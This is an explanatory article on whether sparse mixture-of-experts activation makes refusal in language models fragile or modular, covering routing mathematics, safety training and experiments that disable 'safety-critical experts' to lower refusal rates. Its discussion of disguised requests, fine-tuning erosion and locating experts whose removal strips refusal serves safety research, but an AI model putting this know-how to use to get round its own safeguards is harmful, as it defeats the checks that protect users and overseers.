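# Does Sparse Activation Make Refusal in Language Models More Fragile or More Modular?

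## What are sparse activation and refusal, and what would "fragile" or "modular" mean?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or a piece of one). This is called sparse activation. Most large language models with downloadable weights now have this design, because it lets developers enlarge a model without a proportional increase in the computation per token. Late in training, developers teach chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help poisoning someone. They developed their methods for this mostly on dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether refusal is as robust in sparse models. Some see the division into experts as a weakness, while others see it as a way to make repairs.

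### A transformer layer, dense and sparse

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same structure. For each token the model carries a running vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, up through the stack. Researchers call it the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. Attention comes first and brings in information from earlier tokens. Then comes the feed-forward block, which works on each token separately: it widens the vector, applies a non-linear function and narrows the result back to the original width. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does this:

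$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(x, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{FFN}(x)$$

*From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (Deng, 2026) points out that the vector already carries the relevant context by the time it reaches the feed-forward block. A block that handles one token at a time can therefore respond differently to "shoot" in a question about photography and in a question about a neighbour. Each step adds to the stream without overwriting anything, so what one layer contributes stays available to the layers above it.

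An MoE layer leaves attention alone and replaces the single feed-forward block with several, the experts, plus a router that scores them for each token. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, describe the standard router as one learned matrix (sometimes with a constant added) that turns the token's vector x into one score per expert. The layer keeps the k highest-scoring experts, a set S, and blends their outputs:

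$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i(x)\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}$$

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i, s_i is its score, and g_i is its weight. This "softmax" formula makes the weights add up to 1.

In a layer with four experts and k = 2, the router might give a token scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Only experts 1 and 2 run, because they have the two highest scores. The exponentials of those scores are 7.389 and 2.718, and dividing each by their sum, 10.107, gives weights of 0.731 and 0.269. For simplicity, say each expert returns a single number instead of a vector. If expert 1 returns 4 and expert 2 returns −2, the layer's output is 0.731 × 4 + 0.269 × (−2), or 2.39. Expert 3 would return 5 if it ran, but it doesn't, so that value has no effect on the output.

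Now let the score of expert 3 creep upwards from 0.5. At 0.9 the output is still exactly 2.39, because the score of an unselected expert does not enter the formula. At 1.1 expert 3 displaces expert 2, the weights become 0.711 and 0.289, and the output jumps to 4.29. A dense feed-forward block has no such step in it. (Some models apply the softmax to all the scores and select afterwards, which is how Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, write it. The two weights would then be 0.609 and 0.224, and the missing 0.166 drops out unless the model rescales.)

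Learning is sparse too. Yoon and colleagues work out how the training loss C on a token responds to the score of expert j:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \mathbf{1}[j \in S]\; g_j\; \nabla_y C \cdot \big(E_j(x) - y\big)$$

The term 1[j ∈ S] equals 1 for a selected expert and 0 for any other. Training therefore raises or lowers a selected expert's score depending on whether more of its output would have helped, while an unselected expert gets no signal from that token for either its score or its parameters. In the example, experts 3 and 4 learn nothing from the token, even if it is part of a training example that teaches refusal.

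### Load balancing and shared experts

Without a constraint, routers tend to send a disproportionate share of tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens early on gets more training, becomes more useful and so receives even more tokens. Qiu and colleagues give two reasons to prevent this: the neglected experts contribute little, and when experts are spread across chips, the busiest chip holds up the others. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the sparsely gated layer that later models build on, added penalties for uneven use and reported that models trained without any of these penalties were much worse.

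The usual penalty today is

$$\text{LBL} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts, and f_i counted as a share of all assignments, perfectly even use gives 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If two experts split all the traffic, the penalty doubles to 2.

Whether experts specialise by subject depends partly on how much text the penalty is computed over. Qiu and colleagues note that most training software computes it over a handful of passages at a time. If those passages all happen to be computer code, the router still has to spread them evenly, so no expert can specialise in code. When they computed the penalty over the whole training batch, which mixes many subjects, experts did specialise by subject. Many handled more than 20% of the tokens in mathematical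 text, whereas under the usual method no expert passed 15%. This fits an earlier observation about Mixtral, a widely used open-weight model. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for experts that specialised in a subject and found almost the same selection of experts for arXiv scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy. The patterns they found were closer to syntax; for example, indentation in code went to the same experts. So whether a model has a "chemistry expert" or a "refusal expert" may depend in part on how its developers computed the penalty, a choice made long before any safety training.

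*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) proposes an alternative to the penalty that keeps balancing out of the loss. As *Function Over Form* (2026) describes it, each expert's score carries a small bias, which training software adjusts according to how far the expert's load departs from an even share. These methods do not make the load truly even. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), whose test model has 256 routed experts in each MoE layer, explains its imbalance score with a case in which the busiest expert in the worst layer receives about seven times its even share.

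Some designs add one or more shared experts, which process every token regardless of what the router selects, so that the other experts don't each have to learn the work common to all text. A shared expert is in effect a small dense block inside the sparse layer, and it receives a training signal from every token of every refusal example.

### How sparse current models are

Sparsity here means the share of a layer's routed experts that are inactive for each token. The figures below come from Jiang and colleagues for Mixtral, Deng for Kimi K3 (a Chinese model from 2026), and Yoon and colleagues for the other models. The percentages are calculated by dividing these figures.

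| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Sparsity | Total / active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 75% | 47B / 13B |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 | 87.5% | 7B / 1.3B |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 4 | 0 | 87.5% | 21B / 3.6B |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 | 90.6% | 16B / 2.4B |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 93.75% | 30.5B / 3.3B |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 2 | 98.2% | 2.8T / 104B |

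Total parameters are all the parameters in the model, and active parameters are those it uses for one token. The active count includes attention and everything else outside the experts, so it does not shrink as fast as the share of experts used.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, appears throughout the research on refusal in sparse models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it has 48 layers of 128 experts, or 6,144 experts in total. Each token passes through eight experts per layer, or 384 in all, and a single layer allows about 1.4 trillion different sets of eight. Based on the widths that *Function Over Form* lists for models of the same design, each expert has about 4.7 million parameters, compared with some 176 million for an expert in Mixtral. A finding that "ten experts" matter therefore means something quite different in the two models, because ten experts make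 up about 0.15% of Qwen3-30B-A3B and nearly 4% of Mixtral.

The largest models now use sparse activation too. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral announced in October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time, or just under 5%, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). Mistral plans to release the weights at the end of the month.

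### How developers train refusal

The first and longest stage of training teaches a model to continue text, including harmful text. The model learns to refuse in a later stage, called post-training, usually in more than one step.

In supervised fine-tuning, people (or another model) write examples that pair a request with the right reply, which for a harmful request is a refusal. Training then makes the written reply more probable by reducing a loss, the sum of −log P(token) over the reply's tokens. If the model gives the first token of the refusal a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11, so the model has little left to learn from it.

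Preference training uses comparisons between replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model is trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the chat model to make the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before this step. Jiang and colleagues trained the chat version of Mixtral on supervised examples and then with direct preference optimisation. The Qwen team alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning over four stages, the first two devoted to reasoning in mathematics and code.

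Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that researchers studied these methods primarily on dense models, and that the methods often produce rather superficial refusal. Their losses score the words of a reply and have no term for experts or routers. Where refusal ends up inside a sparse network is therefore a by-product of training, and a developer who wants to know has to examine the trained network.

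### How researchers measure it

Researchers mainly use three numbers to measure refusal. The refusal rate is the share of a set of requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, usually reworded or disguised, that get a harmful answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Researchers often measure it with XSTest, a collection of questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Over-refusal matters because a model that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate and an attack success rate of zero. *SAFEX* (2025), an analysis of safety behaviour in several MoE models, therefore uses three sets of requests: plainly harmful ones, disguised versions of those, and harmless ones.

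Measuring refusal also requires a way to decide which replies count as refusals. A keyword judge searches the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help". This takes little compute and anyone can reproduce it, but it misclassifies replies that apologise and then comply, and replies that contain neither an apology nor usable content. A model judge is a second language model that assesses the whole reply against written criteria. Liang and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini for this. A model judge classifies both kinds of reply more accurately, but its verdicts depend on the wording of the criteria and the choice of model. A gap of a few points between two papers with different judges therefore probably means nothing.

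The choice of judge matters more than usual for sparse models because much of the evidence comes from experiments that disable or alter experts, which may make the model write nonsense. If a model refuses 150 of 200 harmful requests, answers 20 harmfully and garbles 30, its refusal rate is 75% and the true attack success rate is 10%. A keyword judge that counts every reply without an apology as a success would put the attack success rate at 25%, because it would include the garbled replies.

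### Three ways for refusal to be fragile

Researchers call refusal fragile when the model complies with disguised harmful requests, when further training weakens refusal, or when small changes inside the network remove it. A model can have any one of these faults without the others, and a person needs different things to exploit each one.

A user with only chat access can disguise a harmful request by rewording it, wrapping it in a story or otherwise making it look like something else. The disguise succeeds when the model answers a request it would have refused in plain form. The natural measure is the difference in attack success rate between the plain and disguised versions of the same requests.

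Further training can erode refusal even without bad intent, but it requires access to the weights or to a paid fine-tuning service. For example, a firm that trains a chat model on its own customer correspondence may find that the model now refuses less often. Comparing the refusal rate before and after training measures this erosion. In a sparse model, further training can also cause what researchers call routing drift, where the router selects different experts for the same input even though the experts themselves have changed little.

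Removing refusal through an internal change also requires access to the weights, and how much the removal shows depends on how small the change is and what else it breaks. If a network stops refusing after half of it has been damaged, we learn little about refusal. But small changes to a router can have measurable effects. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the router of the final layer, less than 0.001% of the parameters, and this shifted results on competition mathematics in both of the models they tried. They studied reasoning rather than refusal, so their result leaves open whether refusal depends on the router.

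All three are matters of degree, and "more fragile" needs a comparison. If an MoE model stops refusing after training on a thousand harmful examples, that is evidence that sparsity makes refusal more fragile only if a dense model of similar ability and safety training would have kept refusing.

### Three ways for it to be modular

The weakest claim is that refusal is located in identifiable parts of the model. This claim needs causal evidence, because an expert that is active whenever the model declines might be producing the refusal or might only be processing the words of the apology. The test is to disable the expert and see whether refusal falls further than it does after disabling the same number of experts at random. An expert should count as safety-critical only if removing or altering it measurably changes how often the model refuses harmful requests. Papers differ in how they search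 for candidates. *SAFEX* includes experts that are active when the model meets plain harmful requests but not disguised ones, while Liang and colleagues select experts that are unusually active when a disguise succeeds. Both use the term "safety-critical experts", but there is no reason to expect their lists to match.

A stronger claim is containment, which means that damage to one part does not spread to others. For example, the damage is contained if fine-tuning on bad medical advice changes a few experts that handle medicine, but the model still declines requests about weapons. Being able to locate a fault does not guarantee that it is contained, because the experts all add to the same residual stream, and a fault in a low layer can disrupt everything above it.

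Separability is the claim with the most practical value because it means developers can repair or remove one part without affecting the rest of the model. Liang and colleagues aim for it by retraining selected experts with the router frozen. Some developers go further and train models from the start so that particular experts can be removed without damaging the rest. Testing separability requires measuring more than the refusal rate, because the edited model must also keep its general abilities and a low rate of over-refusal.

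### Why both can be true

"Fragile" and "modular" are compatible descriptions of the same network, though the literature to some extent presents them as rivals. *SAFEX* calls the dependence of refusal on particular experts a vulnerability, while Liang and colleagues use a similar dependence to identify where repairs should be made.

Suppose refusal in Qwen3-30B-A3B depended mostly on twenty experts, a number chosen only for illustration. They would hold about 94 million parameters, or about 0.3% of the model. A developer who found that an update had weakened refusal could restore those twenty experts from a backup, test again and keep the rest of the update. Someone who wanted to remove refusal would also need to find and change only those twenty. If refusal were spread thinly over all 6,144 experts and the attention layers, neither repairing nor removing it would be easy.

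Who benefits from being able to find refusal in a model depends on who has the weights. If a company serves the model only over the internet, outsiders can't edit its experts, so finding refusal mostly helps the company. Once the weights are public, anyone can repair refusal or remove it, and someone who wants to remove it can do so after any repairs have been made.

The two properties are still less closely linked than the example suggests. Refusal could sit in a few identifiable experts that overlap enough that losing any one makes no difference. It would then be easy to find but fairly hard to break. Refusal could also be spread so widely that no small edit removes it, yet still fail when a request is simply disguised, because disguising a request changes only the input and requires no knowledge of where refusal sits. Knowing where refusal sits is therefore most useful for predicting the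 effects of internal changes, somewhat useful for further training, and of very little use for disguised requests.

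## Why might sparsity weaken refusal, and why might it protect it?

Sparse activation could weaken refusal because each expert sees less of the safety training, or because training covers few of the possible sets of experts. Refusal could also be weaker because small changes can make the router switch experts, or because refusal ends up in only a few experts. On the other hand, sparsity could protect refusal, since a sparse model has more parameters for the same computation, keeps different skills in different experts, and may have experts that can stand in for one another. Most of the theory behind these arguments comes from statistics and image classification, so applying it to refusal requires extra assumptions. Some of the arguments also conflict.

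### Each expert sees less of the safety training

An expert learns only from the tokens it processes. If a balanced router selects 8 of 128 experts for each token, each expert processes 6.25% of the training tokens. When a developer trains a model on 10,000 refusals of 100 tokens each, a dense feed-forward block learns from all 1 million tokens, but each expert learns from about 62,500 and might therefore learn refusal less reliably.

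Whether the smaller share matters depends on how much each expert has to learn by itself. Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026), in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, studied how much error remains after fitting an MoE to n examples. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they found that the error is at most on the order of

$$\frac{K d_e + d_g}{n}$$

where K is the number of experts, d_e is the number of parameters in each, and d_g is the number in the router. All K experts count here, not only the active ones, because different inputs activate different experts and the model has to learn every one of them. A layer with 128 experts has 16 times as many expert parameters as a dense block the size of eight experts, so by this formula it needs roughly 16 times as many examples to guarantee the same error. It has no such disadvantage against a dense block as large as all 128 experts together. The argument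 therefore works against a dense model with the same active parameters, but not against one with the same total parameters.

The formula describes a worst case. Ghosh and colleagues prove that it can't be improved for linear experts, using an example in which each expert has its own group of inputs and an unrelated task to learn. But refusing a request about poison and refusing one about explosives are probably related tasks, and safety training starts from a network that has already learned a great deal about language. In their experiments, which used four experts and synthetic data, Ghosh and colleagues tested only how the error falls as n grows, not how it depends on the number of experts.

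The figure of 6.25% is also only an average, and load balancing evens out traffic over all text, not over refusals specifically. If the router sent every refusal token to eight of the same 16 experts, those 16 would each process half of the refusal tokens on average and the other 112 would process none. A developer can check this by counting the refusal tokens each expert processes. A more direct way to test whether experts get too few safety examples is to add more. If a sparse model refused less often than a dense one and the extra examples did not narrow the gap, a shortage of examples per expert would be an unlikely cause. The concern has some precedent. *ST-MoE* (2022) considered whether sparse models generalise poorly from fine-tuning and concluded that they require different fine-tuning protocols from dense ones.

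### Safety training covers few of the possible sets of experts

Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has roughly 1.43 trillion possible sets of eight experts. A million training tokens can cover at most a million of these sets, or fewer than one in a million. A disguised request might therefore activate a set that never appeared in safety training, and the model might not have learned to refuse with that set.

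There is little reason to think that the model must learn refusal separately for each set of experts, which would be a serious problem with so many sets. The layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs. If each of eight experts has learned, as part of other sets, to push the residual stream towards refusal, their sum will push it that way too, even if the eight have never been active together. In the analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, the number of sets adds a term that depends only on its logarithm, and the natural logarithm of 1.43 trillion is about 28. For linear routers, which most of these models use, even that term is of no higher order than the term for learning the router.

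*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) proposes splitting experts into smaller ones and presents the larger number of possible combinations as an advantage. Splitting 16 experts into 64 and selecting eight instead of two raises the number of possible sets from 120 to about 4.4 billion, which lets the model combine the knowledge stored in its experts more flexibly.

According to *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026), Nuriyev and Kulp reconstructed input tokens from the selected experts alone with 91.2% accuracy. The router's selections therefore depend closely on the tokens, and familiar words probably activate familiar sets of experts much of the time.

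The argument could still hold if experts interact badly, for example if one expert cancels out what another contributes. To test this, researchers could route harmful requests through new combinations of experts that were each active often during safety training. If the refusal rate stayed the same, the trillion unvisited sets of experts would not matter much.

### A small change can make the router switch experts

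In the four-expert layer from the previous section, expert 3 replaced expert 2 once its score passed 1.0, and at 1.1 it supplied 0.289 of the output. At the tie, the output jumps by

$$g \times (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}})$$

where g is the weight of the expert that drops out. Here that is 0.269 × (5 − (−2)), or about 1.88. If experts 2 and 3 had returned the same value, there would have been no jump at all.

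This weakens refusal only if harmful requests fall close to a tie, the two experts contribute differently to refusal, and later layers don't make up for the change. The size of the jump also depends on how many experts the router selects. The expert that drops out always has the lowest weight among those selected, so its weight can't exceed 1/k, which is 50% when the router selects two experts and 12.5% when it selects eight. But Qwen3-30B-A3B makes a separate selection in each of its 48 layers, so a request has many chances to cause a switch.

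The routing margin is an easy way to measure how close a token is to switching experts. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines it as the gap between the k-th highest score and the next one. In the example, the margin starts at 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, a small change to the router's parameters switches experts only for inputs in narrow bands around the ties. This argument would be much weaker if the margins on harmful requests were large compared with the changes in score that rewording causes.

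In *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) proved that an input that drifts at random almost surely reaches a tie eventually, and that the first tie almost surely involves just one pair of experts. They acknowledge that deliberate changes may behave differently from random drift. To remove the jumps, they also tested a smoothed model that admits experts whose scores fall just short of the cut, with weights that rise gradually from zero. They compared it with *ReMoE* (2024), which avoids jumps by admitting every expert that scores above zero.

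The table gives their perplexity results for small language models with 16 experts per layer, on ordinary text and on text altered by an attack. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Ordinary text | Attacked text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard router, two experts | 35.52 | 44.18 | 24.4% |
| ReMoE | 35.35 | 44.00 | 24.5% |
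| Smoothed router, 2.5 experts on average | 34.35 | 42.85 | 24.7% |

Smoothing improved the results on both kinds of text, as Tran Huu and colleagues emphasise. But the attack raised perplexity by about the same proportion whether or not the model had jumps, so the jumps don't seem to have caused the vulnerability, at least in these small models.

### Refusal may end up in only a few experts

Safety training mainly changes the experts that process harmful requests and refusals. If the router sends most of those tokens to the same few experts, the model may come to depend on them for refusal. It could then stop refusing when those experts fail or when the router sends a disguised request to other experts.

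*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) gives theoretical support for the idea that routers specialise in this way. In the setting it analyses, the data fall into clusters, and the router learns to send each cluster only to experts that specialise in it. Some designs also have no obvious place for refusal other than the routed experts. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger relative of Qwen3-30B-A3B that also uses 8 of 128 experts, has no shared expert. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), it relies on its routed experts to develop the abilities that all text requires.

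The more refusal is concentrated in a few experts, the less a shortage of training per expert can explain weak refusal, because an expert that processes half of all refusal tokens is trained on many examples. Concentration and undertraining can both weaken refusal in the same model only if they affect different requests. For example, plain requests might go to a few well-trained experts while disguised ones go to experts that were rarely trained on refusals.

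Refusal would also have to be more concentrated than in a dense model for this to count as a weakness of sparsity, because a dense block can depend on a few of its neurons too. The argument would fail if disabling the suspected experts lowered the refusal rate no more than disabling random ones. The next section covers experiments of this kind.

### More parameters for the same computation

The case that sparsity protects refusal begins with how sensitive a network is to changes in its input. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

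$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs x and x'. If L is 2, moving the input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.02. A model with a low constant is harder to fool with small changes.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) starts from a result by Bubeck and Sellke. A function with P parameters that fits N training examples with D input dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(ND/P). More parameters therefore allow a smoother function, regardless of how much computation the function uses. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about nine times as many total parameters as active ones, so its minimum is about a third of the minimum for a dense model with 3.3 billion parameters. However, training isn't guaranteed to get anywhere near that minimum. The extra parameters also increase the number of examples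 needed in the formula of Ghosh and colleagues, so they might weaken refusal as well as protect it.

If the argument is right, adding experts should make a model more robust when everything else stays the same. Puigcerver and colleagues tested this with image classifiers. In models trained on JFT-300M, a private Google dataset of labelled images, robustness improved up to 16 experts and then levelled off. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, a smaller public dataset, all the models with more than two experts did about equally well under attack. The fine-tuning result is more relevant to refusal, because models also learn refusal in a relatively short stage at the end of training.

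### Separate experts for separate tasks

Puigcerver and colleagues also worked out when splitting the work between experts lowers the Lipschitz constant, assuming linear experts and a fixed assignment of inputs to experts. Suppose one group of inputs varies only in the first of two coordinates, and the right answer is 3 times that coordinate. Another group varies only in the second, and the right answer is 4 times that coordinate. A dense linear model needs the weights (3, 4), and its Lipschitz constant is the length of that vector, √(9 + 16) = 5. Two separate experts need only (3, 0) and (0, 4), with constants of 3 and 4. With E such groups in perpendicular directions and equally demanding tasks, each expert's constant is smaller than the dense model's by a factor of √E, or about 5.7 for 32 experts.

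The advantage disappears when the groups overlap, and it can reverse. If one group has the input 1 and the answer 3, and the other has the input −1 and the answer 3, the best single linear function through zero has a slope of 0, while the two experts need slopes of 3 and −3. The dense model is then less sensitive but gets both answers wrong. A model that refuses every request is also completely insensitive to rewording, so low sensitivity does not guarantee good behaviour.

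When the router is learned rather than fixed, there is a second source of sensitivity. For two experts that are blended smoothly, with weights p₁ and p₂, it contributes at most

$$p_1 p_2\,\|f_1(x) - f_2(x)\|\,\|s_1 - s_2\|$$

to the sensitivity at x, where f₁ and f₂ are the experts' outputs and s₁ and s₂ are the vectors the router uses to score them. If the outputs are 4 and −2 and the scoring vectors are 2 apart, this comes to 3 when the weights are equal, but only 0.12 when they are 99% and 1%. A model is therefore fragile where two leading experts have similar weights and compute very different things. The proof covers models that run every expert on every input. With top-k selection the output can jump, and no finite Lipschitz constant exists at all.

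Sparsity would be more likely to protect refusal if harmful requests looked quite different from harmless ones inside the network and the router sent them to different experts. This separation is doubtful for the hardest requests. A question about killing a process on a computer shares much of its wording with a question about killing a person, so the two may well go to many of the same experts.

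Keeping tasks apart could also protect refusal from later training. If a model learns accounting mostly in experts that play no part in refusal, that training is less likely to damage refusal. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found reduced interference in toy models, where dividing features among experts meant that fewer features shared the same neurons. The dense model still had a lower loss than every sparse one, though it used all 20 of its hidden units on each input while the sparse models used four or five. A developer could test this in a real model by fine-tuning it on harmless text and recording which experts change. If they were mostly the experts that process refusals, separation would offer little protection.

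### What happened when researchers attacked image classifiers

Puigcerver and colleagues tested their theory on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process each patch as a token. In their sparse model, every second feed-forward layer had 32 experts and used two per token. They compared it with a dense model of the same basic design and with a larger dense model.

| Model | Total parameters | Computation per image (GFLOPs) | Error on normal ImageNet images |
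|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 102 million | 8.9 | 19.3% |
| Sparse, 32 experts | 981 million | 12.4 | 17.8% |
| Larger dense | 194 million | 17.9 | 17.2% |

They attacked each model by changing the pixels in 40 steps, each chosen to increase the model's error, with a limit on how much any pixel could change. With a limit of only 0.001, the smaller dense model's top label was wrong for 74.4% of JFT-300M images, up from 60.7%. The sparse model made fewer errors than the smaller dense one over a wide range of limits, and roughly as many as the larger dense one. The sparse model kept its advantage when they trained both base models on attacked images, though this training raised their error rates on normal images to 49.8% and 51.7%.

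They describe this as greater robustness for the same amount of computation, but the sparse model used 39% more computation per image. It was also more accurate before the attack, so part of its advantage may come from being a better classifier. They report no error bars. Later results are mixed. *Robust Experts* (2025) describes one study in which sparse and dense vision models responded similarly to adversarial training, and another that found sparse language models can be more robust, depending on how developers train and run them.

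### Experts that can stand in for one another

The attacks on images also changed which experts the router selected. In the first MoE layer, the rate of change reached about 0.2 under the standard attack and about 0.5 under a stronger one. The rate is the fraction of experts selected before or after the attack that were not selected both times. If every affected token swapped one of its two experts, a rate of 0.5 would mean that about three quarters of the tokens were affected. Since the sparse model still did better than the dense one, Puigcerver and colleagues infer that tied experts often produce similar outputs, but they did not compare the outputs directly.

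Language models provide better evidence for this. Yoon and colleagues took correct mathematical solutions from Qwen3-30B-A3B and replaced the experts in the model's final layer with other sets of eight, drawn from the 32 highest-scoring experts. On 78.7% of tokens, the alternative sets gave the correct next token an average probability above 90%, and the best set they found improved on the router's choice by only 0.2 percentage points. But on the 6.9% of tokens where the model was least certain, the router's choice gave the correct token a probability of 40.2%, while the best alternative gave it 60.6%.

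When a request is plainly harmful, the model may be almost certain to begin with a refusal, so swapping experts would change little. But if a disguise makes the model about equally likely to refuse or answer, the choice of experts could determine which it does. Redundancy among experts would then protect refusal only when the model was already likely to refuse.

Experiments during training suggest the same. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that each reinforcement learning update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base changed about 10% of the experts the model used for the same response. This made the probabilities of individual tokens fluctuate drastically, but according to Zheng and colleagues, the probability of the whole response did not. That stability is more reassuring if refusal depends on the whole response than if it depends on the first few tokens.

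Experts are not all interchangeable. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) reports an experiment that forced tokens onto different paths through the experts without directly changing the residual stream. A path built from Chinese words about religion made English words about religion seven times as probable, although the generated text changed little. A path associated with clock times had a much more visible effect on code, raising the share of digits in the output to 44 times that under a random path. Whether refusal behaves more like a topic or a format is unknown. Replacing the experts used for harmful requests with the next-highest-scoring ones would help show which it resembles. If refusals fell sharply while the text stayed fluent, that would be strong evidence that redundancy does not protect refusal.

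### Why small changes to pixels are a poor model of reworded requests

A Lipschitz bound on the effect of small input changes is useful for images, because an attack can change each pixel by a tiny amount. Text doesn't allow changes that small. Replacing one word replaces its whole input vector, and a reworded request may differ in length and grammar and share hardly any words with the original. Multiplying a Lipschitz constant by such a large distance gives a bound too loose to predict whether the model will refuse.

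Rewording also affects routing differently. Nuriyev and Kulp found that most input tokens can be recovered from the selected experts, so new wording is likely to change many selections at once, including ones that were not close to a tie. The theory of switching describes what happens near a boundary, but rewording can move a request far across it.

Changing a few pixels in a picture of a dog doesn't change the correct label, but rewriting a request as fiction or adding a professional reason for asking may make it unclear whether a language model should refuse. Some changes in the model's behaviour are therefore correct. An image classifier also gives a single answer, while a language model generates its reply token by token and can begin to refuse and then comply.

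The theory is more useful inside the network, where two wordings of the same request may produce similar vectors after several layers. Researchers can compare the distance between those vectors with the routing margins at that depth. The theory also fits small parameter changes, such as light fine-tuning, better than it fits disguised requests.

### An MoE transformer is only partly sparse

All of these arguments consider only the experts, but every token also passes through the same attention layers and residual stream. The size of this shared part can be worked out from parameter counts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for each token. The other 27.2 billion belong to the 120 inactive experts in each layer, so the eight active experts account for about 1.8 billion. That leaves about 1.5 billion parameters, or 45% of the active total, that don't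 depend on the router. Kimi K3 leaves 98% of its routed experts idle, but the same calculation shows that about 55 billion of its 104 billion active parameters, including its shared experts, are the same for every token.

The parameters that all tokens share, such as those in attention, weaken the case that sparsity makes refusal fragile. They can learn from every token of safety training, rather than 6.25% of them, and they stay active whichever experts the router selects. If the model recognises harmful requests mainly through attention, the router might switch many experts without changing whether the model refuses.

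It weakens the case for protection just as much. New training can damage refusal through the attention layers even if it doesn't change the relevant experts, and a disguised request that causes errors in attention will affect every later expert that reads from the residual stream. How much these arguments matter depends on how much of refusal the experts carry out.

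## Is refusal located in particular experts?

In some sparse models a few experts contribute noticeably to refusal, but no one has shown that refusal is located only in them. The main evidence comes from *SAFEX*, which disabled between 2 and 12 experts in each of four models and lowered their refusal rates by about 20 percentage points. Other researchers found that the router selects nearly the same experts whether a model refuses or complies, and one has argued that refusal depends on the router rather than on any expert. These results conflict less than they seem to, because some only show which experts are active during refusal, and the others come from interventions that alter the model to very different degrees.

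### Searching for safety-critical experts

The search in *SAFEX* starts by counting. For each expert e and each set of requests X, it calculates

$$p(e \mid X) = \frac{\text{tokens that expert } e \text{ processes}}{\text{all tokens}}$$

and the count includes the tokens of the model's replies. The average share in Qwen3-30B-A3B is 6.25%, so an expert with a share of 15% is more than twice as busy as the average one.

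The ranking could depend on which requests happened to be in the sample. To guard against this, *SAFEX* borrows an idea from statistics called stability selection. It draws several samples of requests, lists the N busiest experts for each, and keeps only those that appear on every list:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{top}} = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K} \text{Top-}N\big(p(e \mid X^{(k)})\big)$$

If three samples give the lists {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, E}, only A and B are kept. This removes an expert that was listed only because one sample contained many questions about fraud. It doesn't remove such an expert if the whole collection contains many questions about fraud, because then every sample does too.

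The procedure produces one stable list of experts for plain harmful requests and another for disguised versions of them. Experts on both lists form the "harmful content detection group", because the content is harmful in both cases and these experts may be detecting it. Experts on only the plain list form the "harmful response control group", because the model usually refuses the plain requests and more often answers the disguised ones. If the plain list were {1, 2, 3, 4} and the disguised list {3, 4, 5, 6}, experts 3 and 4 would be the detection group and experts 1 and 2 the control group.

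The counting does not justify these names. *SAFEX* compiles a list for harmless requests, but neither definition uses it, so an expert that is active on all text would count as a detector of harmful content. *SAFEX* notes that the pattern for harmless requests resembles the one for plain harmful requests. Disguising a request also changes its length and style as well as the model's response, so an expert that mostly handles short, direct questions would fall into the control group by appearing on the plain list and not on the disguised one. The count also includes replies, so some experts may be on the list only because they process the words of an apology.

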